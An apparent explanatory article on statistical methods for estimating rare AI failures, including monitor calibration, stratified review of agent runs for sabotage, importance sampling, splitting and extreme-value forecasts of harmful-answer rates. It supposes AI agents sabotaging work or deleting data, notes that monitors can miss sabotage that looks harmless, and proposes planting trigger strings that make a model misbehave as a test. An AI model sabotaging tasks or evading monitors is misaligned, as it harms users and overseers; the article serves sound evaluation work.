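King and Zeng wanted political scientists to use this design to study war. Each of their 303,814 observations was a pair of countries in one year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 (0.34%) involved a conflict. Many of the other pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, had little to do with each other. King and Zeng argued that researchers could keep all the conflicts and a small random sample of the rest. This would save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data, or let researchers measure fewer cases much better.

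The usual model for such data is *logistic regression*, which calculates the logarithm of the odds of an event as a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the explanatory variables. Keeping every conflict and discarding most of the peaceful pairs multiplies the odds of conflict by the same factor for every kind of pair. This changes the intercept but leaves the other coefficients alone, so researchers can correct the model with one subtraction:

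corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln{[(1 − *τ*) ÷ *τ*] × [*ȳ* ÷ (1 − *ȳ*)]}

Here *τ* is the share of events in the population and *ȳ* is their share in the sample. King and Zeng call this *prior correction*.

*Rare Events Logistic Regression for Dichotomous Dependent Variables with relogit* (Choirat, Gandrud and colleagues, 2017) applies the correction to a sample of 3,126 observations, a third of which are conflicts. (It calculates *τ* as 1,042 ÷ 303,772, using a slightly different total, but this makes no practical difference.) The correction subtracts 4.98 from the intercept, which divides the odds of conflict by 145. For a pair of countries with average characteristics, the corrected model gives a 0.24% chance of conflict in a year, compared with about 26% without the correction. The coefficient for sharing a border needs no correction, and implies that neighbours have about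 61 times the odds of conflict.

Researchers can instead weight the observations when fitting the model. Each event gets a weight of *τ* ÷ *ȳ* and each non-event a weight of (1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *ȳ*), so a peaceful pair in this sample counts 145 times as much as a conflict. Prior correction is slightly more precise if the model has the right form, but weighting is more reliable if it doesn't, which King and Zeng consider common in social science. Weighting makes the usual standard errors badly wrong, so researchers need a more robust formula. In Choirat and colleagues' example, major-power status multiplies the estimated odds of conflict by about 11 with prior correction but about 5 with weighting, which suggests that the model may not fit well.

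Both methods require *τ*. Researchers can calculate it for wars from historians' lists, but nobody has a list of all the sabotage by AI agents. Choirat and colleagues' software also accepts a lower and an upper bound for *τ* and returns a range of answers, which is more honest when a developer can only guess the value.

### What does a score of 50% mean?

The earlier adjustment for a monitor trained on a balanced set was a case of prior correction, which works for any mix. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on a sample in which 10% of runs are harmful, but only one in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic. The correction is easier to apply to the odds:

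odds in traffic = odds in sample × [*τ* ÷ (1 − *τ*)] × [(1 − *ȳ*) ÷ *ȳ*]

With these numbers, the odds are multiplied by 1/9,999 and then by 9, which is the same as dividing them by 1,111. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 in the sample, so the odds in traffic are 1 to 1,111, a probability of about 0.09%. Other scores change as follows:

| Score from the monitor | Probability in real traffic |
|---|---|
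| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 8.2% |
| 99.9% | 47% |

A run that scores 10% is no more suspicious than average. Small differences matter at the top of the scale, where a run that scores 99% is probably a false alarm but one that scores 99.9% has an even chance of being sabotage.

### The same correction in fraud detection

Banks face the same problem when they train fraud detectors. They often keep every known fraud and discard most of the legitimate transactions at random, a method known as *undersampling*. If each legitimate transaction has a probability *β* of staying in the training data, the odds of fraud there are 1/*β* times too high. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues published a correction in 2015:

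*p* = *βpₛ* ÷ (*βpₛ* − *pₛ* + 1)

Here *pₛ* is the probability from the model trained on the reduced data, and *p* is the corrected probability. The formula is another form of prior correction. To make 10% of the training data harmful in the running example, the company would keep 900 of its 999,900 harmless runs, so *β* would be about 0.0009. The formula again corrects a probability of 50% to 0.09%, and it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged.

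Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much uncorrected undersampling harms calibration by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the events happened in five public datasets. In the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the average calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the training set shrinking to about 50 examples, because another small training set gave nearly the same error. But that set was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of changing the share of positives.

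Another of Liu's results matters more to AI developers, who often add artificial examples of misbehaviour to their training data. The formula that corrects for undersampling did not correct for SMOTE, a method that creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. SMOTE changes what the positives look like as well as how many there are, so adjusting for prevalence alone cannot undo it. Liu recommends recalibrating the model on held-out data. This worked well in the study, but it would be harder for sabotage because the held-out data must contain enough real cases. Recalibration can't always replace the formula after undersampling, either. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling, one of the most common recalibration methods, cannot fully correct a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly.

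### Why rare probabilities come out too low

King and Zeng also found a problem that affects purely random samples. When there are few events, logistic regression tends to underestimate their probability.

To see why, imagine all the cases placed along a line, with non-events mostly on the left and events mostly on the right. The model has to find the boundary between them. Thousands of non-events show clearly how far right the non-events extend. But a sample of five events will probably not include the ones farthest to the left, so the boundary ends up too far right, and the model gives too low a probability of an event. In a simple case where only the intercept has to be estimated, the bias in the intercept is roughly

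(*π̄* − 0.5) ÷ [*nπ̄*(1 − *π̄*)]

where *n* is the number of observations and *π̄* is the average probability of an event. The result is negative whenever *π̄* is below one half. Researchers then make the underestimate worse by treating the estimated coefficients as exact. Averaging over the plausible values usually gives a higher probability for a rare event, and King and Zeng provide corrections for both errors.

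Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the number of events matters, not their share of the data. Many researchers had concluded that they could not use ordinary logistic regression if that share was small. In Allison's examples, events make up 2% of cases each time, but 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. With only 20 events in 100,000 cases, the bias could still be substantial.

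King and Zeng's own results support this. When *π̄* is small, their formula is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events, so adding more non-events hardly changes it. Their simulations show the same pattern. They estimated a relative risk, meaning how many times likelier an event becomes when an explanatory variable rises from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The last column shows how far the standard estimate was from the corrected one, on average:

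| Observations | Share that are events | Approximate number of events | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 6 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The difference shrinks steadily as the number of events grows. It is similar in the samples with 28 and 30 events, even though events are almost 20 times rarer in the second.

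Allison recommends Firth's penalised likelihood, a widely available method that reduces the bias, and King and Zeng found that it gives almost the same results as their own method. But no correction can make up for having too few events. When a reader asked about a study with two events among 214 people, Allison replied that "sometimes you just have to give up". A developer who knows of 20 sabotage runs would gain little from another million harmless ones, but finding 20 more sabotage runs would roughly halve the bias.

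### Sampling risky runs more heavily

A developer measuring the prevalence of sabotage doesn't know in advance which runs contain it. *Stratified sampling* can reduce the number of runs that reviewers need to read. The developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and has reviewers read a larger share of the runs in the riskier ones. To correct for this uneven sampling, it gives each run an *inverse-probability weight*, which is one divided by the run's chance of selection. A sabotage run found where reviewers read one run in 50 therefore counts as 50.

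*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used such weights in a study of security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to extend AI agents. One of its two online sources held 64.4% of all the skills but supplied half of the sample, so each skill from it got a weight of 0.644 ÷ 0.50, or 1.29. Each skill from the other source got a weight of 0.71. The study also oversampled skills with scripts and rare types of flaw and used further weights to correct for that.

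Developers can also vary the chance of selection continuously. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples content every day, using risk scores from existing safety models to make suspicious items more likely to be chosen. The scores decide only which items to check, so an item with a high score doesn't count as a violation unless the check finds one. Relying more heavily on the scores finds more violations, but it can make the weights so uneven that the estimate becomes less reliable. (A later section covers methods that apply similar weights to a model's own outputs, such as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).)

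### How one case can dominate the estimate

Suppose a risk score divides the example's million runs into two strata. The high-risk stratum has 20,000 runs, 80 of which contain sabotage. The low-risk stratum has 980,000 runs, including the other 20 sabotage cases. The company can label 10,000 runs and might consider drawing 9,000 of them from the high-risk stratum.

On average, it would find 36 sabotage runs there, each with a weight of 2.2, and correctly estimate that the stratum contains 80. But each of the 1,000 runs it labels in the low-risk stratum has a weight of 980. About 98% of the time, none of these will contain sabotage and the total estimate will be around 80, but about 2% of the time one will, raising the estimate to around 1,060. The method is unbiased because these results average out to 100, but a single estimate will usually be somewhat too low and occasionally far too high.

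The low estimates are more dangerous because they look precise. When the low-risk sample contains no sabotage, the usual formula gives that stratum a standard error of zero, so the company might report 80 sabotage runs with a standard error of about 10. But by the rule of three, 1,000 sampled runs without sabotage are compatible with as many as 2,900 sabotage runs in the low-risk stratum.

If the company finds a sabotage run among the low-risk runs, it should count it in full rather than discard it as an outlier, because discarding such cases would bias the estimate. It should check the label carefully, since a mistaken label would add 980 to the estimate just as a real case would, and then label more low-risk runs if it can. It should also report the count and sample size for each stratum, so that readers can see how much of the estimate depends on one run.

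A better allocation makes these jumps smaller. If every label costs the same, the standard error is lowest when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

stratum size × √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of harmful runs in that stratum. This is *Neyman allocation*. Here it gives 1,262 for the high-risk stratum and 4,427 for the low-risk one, so the company should spend about 78% of its labels on the low-risk stratum, even though that stratum contains only a fifth of the sabotage. The true total is 100 in every row of this table:

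| How the company uses 10,000 labels | Sabotage runs found, on average | Weight of a low-risk case | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 9,000 high-risk, 1,000 low-risk | 36 | 980 | 140 |
| 5,000 high-risk, 5,000 low-risk | 20 | 196 | 64 |
| 2,200 high-risk, 7,800 low-risk | 9 | 126 | 56 |

The 9,000–1,000 split finds the most sabotage but estimates its prevalence less precisely than a simple random sample. The best split is as precise as a simple random sample of about 31,000 runs. Its standard error of 56 is still large when the true number is 100, so a company that needs a precise figure has to label more runs or develop a better risk score.

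In practice, the company would have to guess the share of sabotage in each stratum from a pilot study or earlier data. In this example, it is safer to label too many low-risk runs than too few. With 1,000 labels in the high-risk stratum and 9,000 in the low-risk one, the standard error would be 61, slightly above the lowest possible.

The right allocation also depends on the purpose. A team that wants examples of sabotage to study or to train a monitor on should choose the 9,000–1,000 split. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares ways of choosing tests for language models that write code. It therefore assesses each method on both how many failures it finds and how well it estimates accuracy.

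### Stress tests and representative samples

A stress test uses cases that the evaluators wrote or picked because they expected the model to fail. It can show whether a model can produce the target behaviour and which situations trigger it. A representative sample shows how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Evaluators need to report separate figures for stress tests and representative samples.

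Suppose a model fails 80 of 1,000 stress-test prompts and one of 10,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic. The rates are 8% and 0.01%. Pooling them gives 81 failures in 11,000 prompts, or 0.74%. This figure describes neither set of prompts, and the developer could roughly halve it by adding another 11,000 prompts from traffic, without changing the model.

Weights can't make invented prompts usable for estimating prevalence, because nobody knows how likely those prompts are to appear in real traffic. The high-risk stratum in the earlier example also has a high failure rate, but its runs were drawn from real traffic with known chances of selection, so the company can include them in the estimate.

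OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report, has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand long real conversations, also separates its samples. Some of its user messages came from a proportional sample of all messages, and others from groups selected because they were likely to depend on something said much earlier. Of the two, only the proportional sample can show how common such messages are. The figure there was 3.4%, compared with 3.7% in a broader check of 11,369 messages.

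Stress tests can also mislead people who compare a new model with an old one. OpenAI built its challenging set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose a developer does this with 10,000 prompts, each with a 10% chance of producing a bad answer from the old model, and keeps the roughly 1,000 that produce one. If the new model is exactly as bad as the old one, it will fail about 100 of these, and the failure rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 10% although nothing has improved. The developer can avoid this error by running the old model on the same prompts again and using that second result for the comparison.

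## How can a probability too small to observe be estimated?

Stratified sampling makes each label more useful, but it still depends on finding some failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred million times, its developer may never see one before release, and the rule of three will give only an upper limit. Counting failures also ignores the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer and how close each harmless answer came to failure. An evaluator can sometimes use this information to estimate a rate from thousands of trials when counting would take millions.

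Engineers had used such methods for decades before Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted to estimate how often prompts from a specified distribution produce a certain kind of output, when that output is so rare that random sampling would almost never find it.

To be able to check their estimates, the researchers chose a very simple behaviour, which was whether the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was a particular token. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and prompts made of randomly chosen tokens. For each model and type of prompt, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates, and picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs of the model.

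Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output to the same prompt, so the only randomness was in the choice of prompt. Much of the later work fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the model's answers by estimating the prompt's elicitation probability.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the evaluator draws from a distribution in which failures are more common and then corrects for the difference. The correction is the same inverse-probability weighting that a company can use on sampled traffic, but here it applies to a model's own outputs. The evaluator makes an altered copy of the model, known as the *proposal*, that fails more often. Each output from the proposal gets the weight

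weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the proposal

and the estimated failure rate is

sum of the weights of the failing outputs ÷ number of outputs drawn

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 answers from the proposal and 50 of them are failures, each with a weight of 0.001, meaning the proposal was 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give that answer. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

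The weights here are all equal, so the estimate has a standard error of about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 answers to be as precise. In practice the weights vary, and the reduction in sample size is usually much smaller.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful answers. They first measured how often these occurred by brute force, sending each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, 10,000 times to five open models without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). Another model judged the answers.

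| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one try per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would have appeared equally safe, and Phi-4 almost never harmful. However, the two columns also differ in how the answers were generated, because the models always chose the most probable next token for the single try but chose with some randomness for the 10,000 answers.

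The last column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, about 63% of requests would have at least one "harmful" answer even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge made fewer mistakes than that on its answers, at most about two in 100,000, but the error rate could be different for other models. (The next section deals with grading mistakes.)

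Angell and colleagues built their proposals by adjusting each model's internal activations so that it refused less often. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but also makes the proposal less like the real model, so the weights vary more. They limited this by blending the adjusted model's probabilities with the real model's, or by switching back to the real model after the opening of the answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

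This is good evidence for rates of around one in 1,000. It is weaker at one in 10,000, where the direct estimate is based on a single harmful answer. The comparison also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, which is where importance sampling would be most useful.

Some of the estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in 200 billion. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. The highest estimate among the paraphrases of this request was one in 670, about 300 million times higher. Nobody can verify the first estimate, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence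 of how the model will respond to the same request in different words.

### Why missed failures and extreme weights mislead

Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the real model can. But an estimate that is right on average can still be wrong almost every time, as the example with high-risk and low-risk runs showed.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and that half of these failures are openly harmful while the other half look harmless until the last sentence. The proposal produces openly harmful answers 10% of the time, each with a weight of 0.0005. It produces disguised ones only once in 100,000 answers, each with a weight of 5. About 99.5% of the time, a sample of 500 draws will contain no disguised failures, and the estimate will be about one in 20,000, half the true rate. The other 0.5% of the time, a single disguised failure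 will raise the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. If disguised failures made up 99% of all failures instead of half, the usual estimate would be a hundred times too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If *N* is the number of draws and *r* is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

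(1 ÷ *N*) × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* + *D* ÷ *r*]

The first term inside the brackets is large when the proposal rarely fails. In the second term, *D* measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different failures, and *D* is zero if the proposal makes all of them more likely by the same factor. In the example with disguised failures, the first term is about 9 and the second is about 25,000. For direct sampling from the real model, the terms are 9,999 and zero. Although the proposal fails a thousand times as often as the real model, its estimates therefore have two and a half times the variance of direct sampling.

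The evaluator would probably not notice. In 99.5% of samples, every observed failure has the same weight, so the usual checks on how much the weights vary would show no problem. Yang and colleagues point out that those checks use only the outputs that the proposal produced, and it almost never produces the outputs that matter most.

Researchers have tried to build a better proposal by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The event happens too seldom to train on, so the copy is trained on a related signal that is available for every output. If the event were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A signal that is too broad wastes some samples, but if the signal misses some of the ways the event can happen, the proposal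 leaves those out too, and the penalty can't restore them.

Yang and colleagues tested this on events they could check, mainly whether a particular token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model gives every token a probability at each step, so they could add up the chances of a first appearance over many ordinary texts without waiting for the token to appear. This gave reliable estimates of rates as low as one in a billion. Measuring a rate that low to within 10% by counting would have taken around 100 billion texts.

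The method was tested on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, using 60 events with rates between one in a billion and one in ten million. With 128 draws per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Training each proposal took another 38,400 texts. Even counting those, direct sampling would need over 800 times as many texts for events with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million.

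The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the method at best needed one-eleventh as much computation as direct sampling, and for the most common of these events (about one in 150) it needed almost 150 times as much. Sabotage is much harder to define than a set of three tokens, and there are many more ways to do it.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

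*Subset simulation* uses the fact that an extreme event often lies beyond several milder ones. An evaluator chooses a series of thresholds, each more severe than the last, and multiplies the probability of reaching each threshold from the one before:

*P*(failure) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × *P*(failure given the last stage)

If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but the evaluator only has to measure probabilities of one in ten.

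RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies this to prompts. In one test, the target event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning. RareTrap started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that led to the longest answers. It then made small random changes to these prompts, accepting only changes that kept the answer above the threshold, until it had 1,000 prompts again. It repeated these steps until enough answers reached the target:

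| Stage | Threshold, in tokens | Share of the 1,000 prompts that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 calls to the model. The same number of direct samples would have contained about one such answer.

The study covered ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured very long answers and, for the open-weight models, extreme repetition. Both waste computing power but are not dangerous in the way sabotage is. Among the open-weight models, the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens on one set of prompts ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached the limit on all of the first 200 prompts. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

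These figures can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but they can't predict how often a behaviour will occur in use, because no user writes prompts like these. RareTrap makes each prompt by drawing a random point, using it to select 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a separate model, and joining them together. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. Choosing a different separate model changes the distribution of prompts and can change the estimate greatly. For Qwen3.8-27B, this change lowered the estimated rate of extreme repetition from 5.0% to 0.09%. The paper therefore calls the results "controlled reference measures".

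In four settings, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The study makes no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, although adding stages can extend the formula to them.

Splitting fails when milder events do not lead to the extreme one. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains an odd string that always causes an endless answer, and that a further one in 100,000 causes an endless answer for ordinary reasons. The first 1,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of including the odd string. If they don't include it, the search will probably never find it, because the search makes small changes to prompts that cause fairly long answers. The estimate will then be around one in 100,000, which is one eleventh of the true rate. Repeating the whole procedure helps, but even with ten complete runs there is a 37% chance that none of them starts with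 a prompt containing the string.

Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a sampler by Dorman and colleagues (2026), which uses a score to guide step-by-step changes to a model's outputs. The sampler was accurate for moderately common events but never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000.

The method also needs a score that measures how close a run came to failure. The length of an answer is easy to measure, but an agent may do nothing unusual before it deletes a database. An evaluator could use a monitor's suspicion score to define the stages, but the search would tend to discard sabotage that does not look suspicious. Weighted ensemble sampling, a closely related method, also needs a good measure of progress. In that method, the evaluator copies promising unfinished outputs and divides the original's weight among the copies.

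### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Importance sampling and splitting both search for failures. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each of a modest number of prompts was to elicit the behaviour, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

They relied on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assumed the one known as the Gumbel pattern. They converted each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the score of the worst prompt grows along a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts *n* increases:

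score of the worst of *n* prompts ≈ *α* + *β* × ln *n*

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger values of *n*.

The formula becomes simpler if we write each probability as a power of ten. Every time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The tenth highest of 1,000 is about what we would expect for the worst of 100, so the exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third. Continuing the pattern gives this forecast:

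| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that among 100,000 users, one would send a prompt that fails about once in every 60 tries.

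To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would give one specific sentence of harmful information. They did this from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

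Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. That is large, but some of the true probabilities were smaller than one in 10³⁰. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. For safety, overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it, but about one forecast in three would still give false reassurance. Jones and colleagues did not provide confidence intervals for individual forecasts, so a developer can't tell whether its own forecast is one of those.

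The forecast is fragile because it relies on ten values. If the worst prompt in the example had an elicitation probability three times lower, one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about five times lower, one in 310 instead of one in 60. Fitting a line to the ten points reduces this effect but does not remove it. The ten highest values may also come from a part of the distribution where the pattern does not yet hold. If one user in 50,000 writes in a style that reliably triggers the behaviour, a test of 900 prompts will probably include none from such users, so its ten worst prompts will not reflect that risk.

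Specific sentences are also an imperfect stand-in for harmful answers, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted how many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers contained a telling keyword. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword in 100 answers. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. However, even 500 answers per prompt are too few to measure an elicitation probability of one in a million.

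Importance sampling could supply those smaller probabilities. Angell and colleagues tried this with their paraphrases, using 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so the result does not show that forecasts would be reliable for a set of prompts a hundred times as large as the test set.

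The number of prompts matters as well as the worst one. Even if each prompt is nearly always safe, at least one failure can be almost certain across a large number of them. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure, using tests of 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All of these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold. (A later section covers forecasts from replayed conversations and how they compared with real use.)

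### Extrapolating from a model's activations

Importance sampling over prompts gives an estimate of zero if it finds no failing prompt. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate the failure rate from the model's internal activations on prompts that did not fail.

One way to estimate such a probability is to split each of the model's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and combine every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real activations this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, particularly at extreme values. Suppose each part takes an extreme value on one prompt in 1,000. Both will do so together on one prompt in a million if they are independent, but on one in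 1,000 if the same prompts cause both.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than direct sampling with the same budget. They remained interested in extrapolation because it doesn't depend on finding a failure. However, they had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true rates, partly because their measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true rates in practice, since the methods are meant to estimate them.

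They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. This choice can change which method looks best. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. These are the errors that two existing measures assign to different estimates:

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Wu and Hilton's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
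| 1 in 10 million | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 | 1.4 |

A method that always estimated zero would be useless for deciding whether a model is safe, yet it would score far better on squared relative error than a method whose estimates were always ten times too high. Yang and colleagues found a real case in which the event with the worst estimates seemed to show the largest improvement, because nearly all of those estimates were too low. They preferred to measure errors in orders of magnitude and to treat an estimate of zero as a complete failure.

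Parulekar and Liu also developed a splitting method that moves through the space of activations instead of changing prompts. It looks for activations that make the chosen token the model's top choice, and uses a fitted distribution to stay close to activations that real prompts produce. They tested it on small models of the same kind, with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, it did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

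A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help with a weapon would have reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability. But a method that overestimates in tests on tiny models may not do so on a large one, so developers can't count on this as a safety margin.

### Which method can an evaluator use?

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how far anyone has tested them:

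| Method | What varies | Access needed | Main assumption | Smallest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts | Prompts | Gradients and exact prompt probabilities | The search finds the important failing prompts | About 1 in a billion, for one token in tiny models |
| Importance sampling with adjusted activations | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | The proposal covers every way of failing | About 1 in 10,000, for harmful answers |
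| Importance sampling with a retrained copy | Answers to one prompt | Model weights and a training signal | The signal covers every way of failing | About 1 in a billion, for chosen tokens, using token probabilities instead of counts |
| RareTrap | Artificial prompts | Answers only | Severity rises in steps that the search can follow | Four comparisons with direct sampling, with no accuracy claim far below their range |
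| Extrapolation or splitting in activation space | Prompts | Internal activations | The fitted distribution holds in the extremes | About 1 in a billion, for one token in tiny models |
| Forecast from the worst prompts | Prompts and answers | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | The ten worst test prompts show the pattern, and future prompts are similar | The worst of 90,000 prompts |

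An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers has to use RareTrap or a forecast based on repeated sampling. A developer can use any of the methods. Estimating a rate for real traffic requires a method that varies the prompts, and the prompts have to come from that traffic or something close to it.

The estimates of around one in a billion are all for particular tokens, where researchers could work out the true probability. For harmful answers, where a judge has to read the whole text, researchers have checked the methods only down to rates of about one in 10,000. Developers can already measure a rate that high by direct sampling if they can pay for a few hundred thousand answers. So far, researchers have shown that these methods can make such measurements cheaper, but not that they can reliably measure rarer kinds of harm.

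Evaluators could also test a method with a positive control. They could train a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains one of several strings, and then include one of those strings in exactly one prompt in ten million. They would know the true rate in advance, so a method whose estimate was off by a factor of 1,000 would fail. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises naturally.

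Probabilities are even harder to estimate for agent runs. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason at length first. They describe an extension to longer conversations but did not test it. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its tokens, so small differences between the real model and the proposal build up. If the proposal made each token in a 20,000-token run 0.1% more likely, the weight of the run would be about one in 480 million. Switching back to the real model after the first few steps would avoid most of this build-up, but would help to find sabotage only if those early steps make sabotage more likely later in the run.

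## How do grading mistakes distort a rare rate?

In a large test, a *grader*, often a language model, usually reads each output and labels it as a failure or not. Graders make mistakes, and when the behaviour is rare, false positives can outnumber real failures, as they can with a monitor's alarms.

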